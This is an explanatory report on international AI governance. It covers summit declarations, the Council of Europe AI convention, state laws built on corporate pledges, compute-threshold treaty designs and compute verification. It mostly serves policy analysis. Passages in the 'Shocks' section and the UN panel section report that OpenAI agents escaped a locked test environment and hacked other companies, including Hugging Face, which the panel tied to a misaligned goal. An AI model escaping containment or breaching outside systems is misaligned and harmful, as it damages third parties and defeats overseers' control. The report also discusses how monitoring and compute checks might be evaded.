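The Seoul statement was the most promising for a phased roadmap. Ministers agreed to develop proposals before the Paris summit on when a model's risks would become severe. Shared thresholds could later have triggered binding rules, but the Paris statement contained no such thresholds. The French hosts had widened the agenda to jobs, energy and public services, and the new American administration was openly hostile to regulation. Britain also declined to sign, complaining that the text was unclear about global governance and did too little on national security.

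The United States, Britain and China again joined the same declaration at New Delhi, this time about spreading the benefits of AI. Companies also made new pledges there on sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages. The number of endorsements had roughly tripled since Bletchley, while attention to dangerous models at the summits had declined. This fits Poirier and Hoffman's suspicion that large groups produce weaker texts, but it is not strong evidence because the host governments' priorities and the American president changed over the same period.

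The Paris Call, by contrast, returned to the subject of safety, but with a small group of signatories and without the two countries that matter most. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google and Meta, which had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, did not sign the Paris Call.

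The Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados dealt with safety and access. Its formal result, the Bridgetown Call, urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN Secretary-General asked governments at the summit for a global framework within a year. This combination of control and access is close to the bargain that Stauffacher proposes, but so far neither part includes any binding commitments.

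### The United States and China

Most of the roadmaps eventually need an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology exports. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

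The more useful result came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of principle had no means of verification, and it required little change from either country, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. Still, it was an explicit understanding between the two on a use of AI that both considered too dangerous, and Scher and colleagues would base their opening declaration on it.

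At the United Nations, the United States and China have supported each other's AI proposals when these required little of them. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The General Assembly adopted both non-binding resolutions by consensus. But both countries declined to endorse a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026.

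Measured against the MIRI pathway, the two countries have not finished the first stage. Both endorsed the general texts at Bletchley and New Delhi, but those contain none of the specific promises the pathway starts with. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on training models or announced anything like the second stage's yearly confidential disclosures.

### The one treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has produced the only international treaty devoted to AI. States that join this Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence accept a legal duty to ensure that the development and use of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

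The Council of Europe launched its AI treaty process in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and finished about two years later. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) reports that the European Commission and the United States, which is not a member of the Council, dominated the negotiations. Japan and Israel also took part, but China did not. According to Javadi's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, the negotiators excluded non-governmental organisations from the drafting committee at the request of the United States.

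The negotiators argued most about how the treaty should apply to private companies. The EU wanted it to cover them in the same way as governments, as its own AI Act does. The United States wanted each country to decide for itself, since at the time its own federal rules on AI applied mainly to government agencies. The EU gave in, and Javadi thinks the Americans might otherwise have walked out.

The compromise is in Article 3, which the Council of the EU (2024) reproduces. Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or take other appropriate measures, and it must declare which. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial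 Intelligence and Human Rights* lists declarations from three parties. Norway chose to apply the convention directly, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU said it would rely on the AI Act.

A country could therefore join without putting any new obligation on its AI companies if it judged its existing measures to be enough. The treaty also exempts national security. GPPi expects both exceptions to make the treaty less effective, but argues that the compromises made it easier for countries outside Europe to join.

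The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland, but only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

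With only one ratification, the treaty is not yet in force, and neither is any other AI treaty. According to Eunews, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. At least three of the remaining four must therefore come from countries such as Britain, Norway or Ukraine. If all four arrived by the end of December 2026, the convention would enter into force by 1 April 2027.

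The concession on private companies helped to secure an American signature, but the United States has not ratified the treaty, so the other parties accepted a weaker text and got very little legal commitment in return. Javadi concludes that a strong treaty with fewer members would be better at the UN, with supporters working to bring in others later. Under this strategy of starting with the most committed states, too, the countries with the leading developers could stay outside.

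Even in force, the convention would do little to slow the development of dangerous models, because it sets no compute threshold and does not restrict training. Like the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, it mostly sets out general duties. Any limit on frontier AI would need a protocol or a separate treaty.

### Whether pledges have become law

Several places now have binding rules on AI, but a law that follows a voluntary pledge did not necessarily result from it. A connection is less likely if lawmakers started work on the law before companies made the pledge, or if the law requires different things.

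The EU's AI Act is a poor example of a pledge turning into law, because work on it began before the pledges and it mostly covers other matters. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, two years before the White House commitments, and the final negotiations between the EU institutions began in June 2023, a month before them. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of it concerns uses of AI, with provisions such as a ban on social scoring and strict rules for high-risk systems. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before the first summit, and also owe little to international pledges. With the Council of Europe treaty, the EU reversed the usual order of a roadmap by passing its own law first and then citing that law when it ratified the treaty.

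Pledges had more influence on the details. The Act's rules for general-purpose models require developers to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, which are presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act says little about how to do this, so a code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to a framework much like those promised by companies in Seoul, with defined levels of risk and a commitment not to go ahead when the risk is unacceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Act still binds companies that don't sign. They have to show in some other way that they comply, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them.

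The United States first tried to turn the pledges into law three months after the original White House commitments, when Biden issued an executive order that required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of safety tests. The order gave legal force to some of what the pledges covered. Executive orders are easy to undo because the next president can cancel them alone, and Trump revoked this one in January 2025. As Wang and colleagues observe, nobody revoked the pledges, so they outlasted the binding requirements.

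The best example of a pledge that led to a law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The legislature noted in the law that major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not always consistent or sufficient. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

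Supporters of gradual plans can take some encouragement from California's law, which mainly requires leading companies to do what they had already promised. A year earlier, the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill that would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down and could have held them liable for catastrophic harm. Companies that had written frameworks knew what complying with the later bill would cost, and some of them, including Anthropic, supported it.

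But the law has the same weakness as the Seoul pledge. Developers still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and they can change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and explain the change. A company that set a very high risk threshold and followed it would be within the law. Unlike the Seoul pledge, California's law makes it illegal for developers to ignore their published frameworks, but it does not limit how powerful a model anyone may train.

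National politics could still undo this. A 2026 White House policy framework proposes that federal law override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to the entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) in AGORA, a database of AI policies. It was not yet law when AGORA collected the text in July. If Congress adopted it before making the Accord binding, American companies could have fewer legal duties on frontier AI than they had at the start of 2026.

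## What moves a plan from one stage to the next

AI roadmaps mostly rely on one of five triggers to move from one stage to the next: a date, a number of ratifications, a measured capability, a shock that changes opinion, or the readiness of verification. At the Seoul summit in 2024, ministers promised to work out together when a model's risks become severe, but they had not agreed on an answer by the end of the next summit. An agreed answer could have served as a trigger for replacing pledges with binding rules.

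### Dates and ratifications

A date is the easiest trigger to check. Camelli and de Mooij's UN process sets a date for each draft, and the companies in the White House Accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors. Amodei's proposed law would instead make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

Fixed dates have no connection with the danger. They suit problems that change slowly, and the international carbon-offsetting scheme for airlines uses them to move between phases. A three-year timetable for AI could look prudent when negotiators write it and far too slow a year later. An early date may arrive before anyone has trained inspectors or agreed on what counts as a training run. Companies can also miss a deadline without penalty, as xAI did twice with its safety framework.

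A ratification count shows that enough states are willing to be bound. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to take effect, and eva b's proposed treaty would need members that together have a fifth of the world's GDP and population. Neither condition depends on who is building advanced AI, so either treaty could take effect without those countries. Drafters could instead require members to have 80% of the world's AI chips between them, much as the Paris Agreement required a share of global emissions. But American companies control so many of these chips that the United States could probably block the treaty alone.

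### Measuring the danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Governments would agree on a compute threshold, and developers above it would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause a project only if its audit showed unacceptable risks.

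A conditional treaty could appeal to governments that disagree about how dangerous AI will become. A government that expects AI to stay manageable gives up little by promising to stop development if AI becomes dangerous. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, makes a similar argument about the pace of AI development. People disagree about how much AI can speed up its own development, so they might all accept a limit that applies only if the acceleration happens.

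The tests are the weak point, because a small change in a question's wording can alter a model's score considerably and testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Treaty drafters therefore must decide who carries the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Righetti for tests so convincing that a bad result would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to supply evidence that their models are safe.

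The same evidence can lead to opposite decisions under these two approaches. IFP reports that, as of mid-2025, researchers had found no significant benefit from AI for novices attempting such work. This result would not trigger a pause under Righetti's approach, but it would not be enough to let a developer continue under Miotti and Wasil's, because failing to find a significant effect does not prove there is none.

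OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss, which needs no such trial. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore make its AI much more capable while staying within the limit.

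Other measurements track the danger that pacing is meant to prevent more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. A government could set a trigger on AI's share of the research, since it tracks progress towards recursive self-improvement. But someone has to decide whether an engineer who approves an AI's experiment led the work or only watched it. A company that would have to slow down when AI's share reached 50% would have a reason to credit more of the work to its engineers. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures from inside the company, which would make it harder to understate AI's share.

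### Shocks

Events in 2026 probably changed more minds than any measurement did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes three of them. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

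Amodei's position changed with these events. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic at first backed only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have missed them. After Mythos, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify compulsory testing above a compute threshold and government power to block a release. The June essay reserved tougher measures for when AI looked less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". By the autumn, Amodei was calling for limits on the speed of development. No agreed number triggered either change, and another chief executive could look at the same events and keep the same position.

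Shocks can make governments act quickly, but they do not determine what governments do. The main American response to the events of 2026 was a voluntary accord. IFP also worries about overreaction, and cites a proposed ban on AI data centres as a hasty measure that would also block useful AI. Waiting for a larger shock is also dangerous, because an accident large enough to convince everyone might come only after someone has built a model that could cause a catastrophe.

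### Preparing now and deciding later

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that governments would be prepared before they had to decide whether to slow development. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown or specify what should trigger one. The signatories included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

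OpenAI said in a response quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". This vagueness probably made it easier for rival companies to agree. It also means a government could build every tool the signatories wanted and still not know when to use them.

To fill this gap, IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to write guidelines on which kinds of automated research are too risky and what should happen if a company crosses a threshold. The company would move researchers and computing power from that work to safety research, defences or products for customers. AI could still improve faster than it does today, so this is a much lighter form of pacing than a halt.

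Most of IFP's 23 recommendations would be useful even if the danger never appeared. They include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the testing body and a consortium of government, companies and charities to develop verification. The consortium would run a contest in which teams make mock agreements about how to use real clusters of chips, with prizes for cheating undetected or for catching a cheat. This would test the verification equipment against people trying to defeat it, before a treaty depended on it.

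The trigger is weak because IFP does not ask governments or companies to commit to the guidelines, and crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of a change. Officials would have a plan ready but would still have to win the political argument for it during the emergency.

Amodei's November plan would write more of the decision into law in advance. Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. A compulsory wait between models would apply without officials having to declare an emergency. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

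Congress would have to pass such a law, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The law also would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping its export controls on chips, and IFP would tighten those controls to give the United States more time. These controls may preserve the American lead, but they also give China a reason to suspect that pacing is meant to keep it behind. Amodei notes, however, that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

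### What inspectors could check, and when

Readiness of verification is a natural trigger, since a government may refuse to be bound until it can catch a rival cheating. The available checks differ greatly in maturity:

| Check | What it can establish | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and satellites | Where large data centres are | Now |
| Declarations of data centres | How many chips a site has and how long they run | Now for cloud companies, which keep these records for billing |
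| Inspections | What code and data a training run uses | Once governments grant access and train inspectors |
| Chip tracking | Whether a country has more chips than it declared | Sooner for new chips than for those already sold |
| Devices that report how chips are used | Whether chips are training a model, and on what scale | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites research estimating that meters built into chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if work had begun in earnest in December 2026. NVIDIA's H100 chips already count their operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and the chip's owner could tamper with them. Ansari argues that treaty hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can see that someone has tried to tamper with it.

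The checks that are ready now are coarse. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, and electricity use gives a rough idea of its size. But power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari notes that nobody has published a study of how often this method would raise a false alarm. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but researchers have not systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

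Declarations have a similar weakness. The EU's compute rules and the American ones that Trump revoked relied on companies reporting their own figures, with no independent technical check. Cloud records also leave out companies that own their chips, and a customer can split a large job among several providers. Inspectors can examine a site much more closely, but only if it has been declared or discovered.

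Scher and colleagues insist on tracking chips that companies have already bought. New chips will soon outnumber the existing stock, but the existing chips still matter if enough of them could be hidden for a dangerous training run. To track them, the proposal combines sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Export controls alone are not enough, because officials lose track of many chips after the sale.

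Verification devices attached to existing data centres could be ready before new chips are. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a hardware firm that develops such devices, describes its own pilot. Equipment copies the network traffic of a rack of NVIDIA chips so that another computer can repeat part of the work and check that the results match. Lucid Computing is testing other methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the results. These tests involve racks, while a treaty would have to cover data centres with tens of thousands of chips. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. *Plan A* allows one or two years to prepare its monitoring technology, and the Oxford report on verification estimated that a serious effort would take a few years.

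In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want auditors to check how a company divides its computing power. Each company would log every job in a database and publish the totals. In their illustration, research on making AI more capable falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20% under pacing. They accept that the basic method would not hold up against companies with strong reasons to cheat, but think more checks could keep the error to about 6%.

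Governments can accept a limit before the best verification devices are ready, but only a crude one. Satellites and inspectors might be enough to check that a data centre has shut down. If it may keep serving customers but not train new models, inspectors have to tell the two activities apart. IFP warns that pacing without better verification could turn into a pause. Mild limits on AI can therefore be harder to check than severe ones, which is a problem for the usual gradual approach of starting with mild limits.

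Waiting until verification technology is ready also gives opponents an easy way to delay the next stage. A government that dislikes the treaty can underfund the research, or keep objecting that the equipment is not yet reliable, because no test will ever prove that cheating is impossible. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a passing score, such as detecting nine out of ten hidden training runs in a trial.

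### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how these checks would support a numerical limit. A university could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the university's government would have to report it and give the treaty's technical body supervised access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, even if the university were French. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could pause it if the model developed worrying abilities.

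The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. It sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for any further training of models that existed before the treaty. Otherwise, a company could comply with the ban on large new models and keep improving the large ones it already had.

The limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored clusters is meant to make an illegal training run too slow to be worthwhile. One H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 can perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. Chips rarely run at full speed during training. At half speed, 16 H100s would take about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

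A small hidden cluster could therefore complete a run that legally needed approval, but would take years to complete a banned one. Someone could try to go faster by linking many small clusters in different buildings. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, but inspectors would have to discover the connection.

Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses, and other drafters have guessed very differently. In the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some proposals also have a middle zone in which only a joint international laboratory could train models.

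### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Since 10²⁶ is the threshold in California's law and was the threshold in Biden's executive order, a rule based only on the size of each training run would have missed these models, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June, although McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

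Better algorithms may weaken any fixed compute threshold faster than Scher and colleagues assumed. They expected efficiency to triple each year, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it grows about sixfold. For a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the table gives the compute needed to match it in later years and the number of H100s that could do the work in 100 days at half speed.

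| Years from now | Compute at threefold gains | H100s needed | Compute at sixfold gains | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 23,400 | 10²⁶ | 23,400 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 7,800 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3,900 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,600 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 650 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 870 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 110 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 290 | 7.7 × 10²² | 18 |

The MIRI draft would still ban this training run after four years with threefold gains, but with sixfold gains the run would fall below the ban's threshold during the third year. After four years, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could complete it in about 113 days. Inspectors could enforce the treaty easily at the beginning, but by then enforcement would depend on finding half a million dollars' worth of chips.

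Progress may not follow either curve. A single discovery can cause a jump, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. Patel and Han (2026), however, found smaller gains in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, when they trained models with public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency slightly less than doubled each year. But their largest experiments used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and companies have methods they do not publish.

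Given the finding about data, the draft's restrictions on research could leave most of the progress unrestricted if they covered only new model designs. The draft defines training methods to include selecting and creating data, so the approved list would cover both data and model designs.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, applies the problem to *Plan A*, which would publish new algorithms because every cluster large enough to exploit them would be monitored. If frontier models already need less compute than outsiders thought, small hidden clusters could become dangerous sooner. Someone replied that the disclosure covered most but not all of the year's models, so the most powerful ones may have used more compute. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP also still takes tens of thousands of chips several months, and inspectors have a good chance of noticing that.

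Treaty members can respond by lowering the threshold. To keep up with sixfold annual gains, the threshold in the MIRI ban would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and 2.8 × 10²² after two. Each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under the rules. Miotti and Wasil propose that members review their threshold at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler, who study compute thresholds, think a review every couple of months may be necessary. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. If the two could not agree, the old threshold would stay in place and become weaker every month.

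### Suspending, leaving and ending a halt

A plan can also move backwards if a government withdraws. The MIRI draft requires a withdrawing government to give a year's notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. These terms are meant to stop it from racing ahead before others can respond. Removing the chips matters more than the notice, because a country that kept 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP about 23 days after its obligations ended.

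But a government that left the agreement because it wanted to race would have little reason to give up its chips. The other members would have to make it comply, first through diplomacy and sanctions and then by disrupting its AI projects. *Plan A* addresses the same problem by placing data centres where a rival could destroy them. Scher and colleagues also considered a treaty under which countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI.

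Governments sometimes suspend a treaty instead of leaving it, as Russia did with its last strategic arms treaty with the United States. If only states that withdrew from an AI treaty had to hand over their chips, a government could announce a suspension, close its data centres to inspectors and keep its chips. Drafters could prevent this by applying the same requirement to any member that shut inspectors out for more than a few weeks.

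Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending a halt, including an alignment field that has solved problems successfully for years, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Someone would have to judge whether these conditions had been met, and the people best qualified to do so may be researchers who want to resume the halted work or who have opposed it for years.

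Under the draft, the council makes the political decision, and the United States and China each have a veto. The council could relax the halt gradually by raising the threshold, without first declaring superintelligence safe. The veto protects each country from a rival that wants to resume too early, but it also lets either one prolong the halt for its own advantage. If China were catching up in chip production, for example, it might gain from a few more years of delay, regardless of progress in alignment research.

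The halt could also end without a decision by the council. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government could decide based on intelligence it was unwilling to share, long before researchers had met any of the conditions for ending the halt safely.

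## When institutions are created, and with what powers

The council in the MIRI draft would start work when the limits it supervises take effect. Governments could instead create an institution years before the limits, to study the problem or develop standards. They could also accept limits first and add an institution later.

There are precedents for creating an institution before, alongside or after the rules it oversees. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, thirteen years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave it most of its inspection work, took effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention created its own inspectorate when it entered into force in 1997. Governments began cutting tariffs under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1948 but did not found the World Trade Organization until 1995.

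A body created before any limits exist can train staff and work out methods before anyone depends on them, but it has nothing to enforce and may lose political support while it waits. A body created at the same time as the limits has a clear job but needs inspectors immediately. The countries that signed the chemical weapons treaty eased this problem by setting up a preparatory commission four years before the treaty took effect. The quickest way to start is to accept limits without a body, as in ControlAI's plan, which puts national bans before international institutions. Until those institutions exist, however, each government has to judge for itself whether the others are complying.

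### How the atomic energy agency gained its powers

The Baruch Plan of 1946, the first American plan for controlling nuclear technology, would have created an international authority at once. The authority would have owned or managed all potentially dangerous nuclear activity, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a much weaker plan to the UN General Assembly, under which the nuclear powers would give uranium and other fissile material to an agency that would distribute it for peaceful uses such as generating electricity. Eisenhower hoped this would also reduce the amount available for weapons. The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA, but it never became the large fuel bank Eisenhower had described, because the countries with nuclear material mostly supplied their customers directly.

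The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was required by its founding statute to promote nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help did not serve military purposes. It could inspect only projects that it had assisted or that governments had asked it to inspect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that its first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

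The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, made inspections compulsory for most of its members. Countries without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material, and members could export such material to these countries only if it would be inspected. The negotiators could give this work to the IAEA, which already had staff, rules and some experience. Even so, the agency did not agree on a model for the new inspections until the early 1970s.

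Those inspections had a serious weakness, because they mainly checked material that a country had declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty and regularly admitted inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special authority from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site that the routine inspectors had been visiting for years.

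In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for stronger inspections. It requires countries to declare more of their nuclear activities, and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and test the surroundings for traces of nuclear material. Each country has to accept the protocol separately, and some, including Brazil, long declined.

The agency became much stronger over these forty years, but mostly because of events outside it. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and later the discovery in Iraq showed that the existing checks were inadequate. Both times governments had to agree to new legal powers. The agency's existence made those powers easier to design and use once governments wanted them.

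### Science before negotiations

An early institution can also have no enforcement role. Two UN bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. Governments began negotiating a climate convention a few months later and adopted it in 1992, without binding limits on emissions.

The IPCC summarises research without recommending policies. Governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This is slow and encourages cautious wording, but it makes it harder for governments to dismiss the findings in later negotiations.

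France and Canada proposed a panel for AI similar to the IPCC in 2018. *International AI Institutions* cites Roberts's objection that the IPCC followed almost two decades of international climate assessments. Its founders could therefore build on an established field, whereas researchers agree much less about the risks of AI. The review also cites Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who warn that a panel on digital technologies would struggle to get data. Researchers need a company's permission to study its unreleased AI model, while climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves.

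### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in a single resolution. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects.

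The UN chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly had created the panel by consensus, but the United States called for a vote on appointing its members. According to the United Nations, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and the members' terms began in February 2026. The members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

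The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, mainly warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The complexity of the tasks that AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, according to a Reuters account in The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). The panel also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to regulate AI well but may find that it is too late to act once the evidence is clear. This makes it risky to finish the science before negotiating.

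The panel has worked much faster than the IPCC. Its members wrote the first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). On 21 September they published a brief on how OpenAI's escaped agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), lists three conditions present in the incident: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The brief finds that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones, though it does not predict a severe loss of control.

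The panel can work this fast partly because governments do not have to approve its findings, but they can also ignore these findings more easily than ones they have endorsed line by line. Its mandate limits it to analysing existing research. It has no right to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's records, so what it can learn about an incident depends largely on what companies and outside researchers disclose. The mandate also excludes military AI, and with it much of what the United States and China fear from each other.

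### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, while *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200. Well over 160 countries took part, far more than at Bletchley.

Participants in the UN dialogue agreed mostly about access to AI. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs' summary reports growing agreement that AI could help development and that gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries benefit. Participants agreed less on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules based on human rights law, while the statement by the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human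 rights. EJIL: Talk! also found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security.

The meeting's only formal product was the co-chairs' summary, which is not binding. The next meeting, in New York in May 2027, could go slightly further because its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Those could give later negotiators a starting point.

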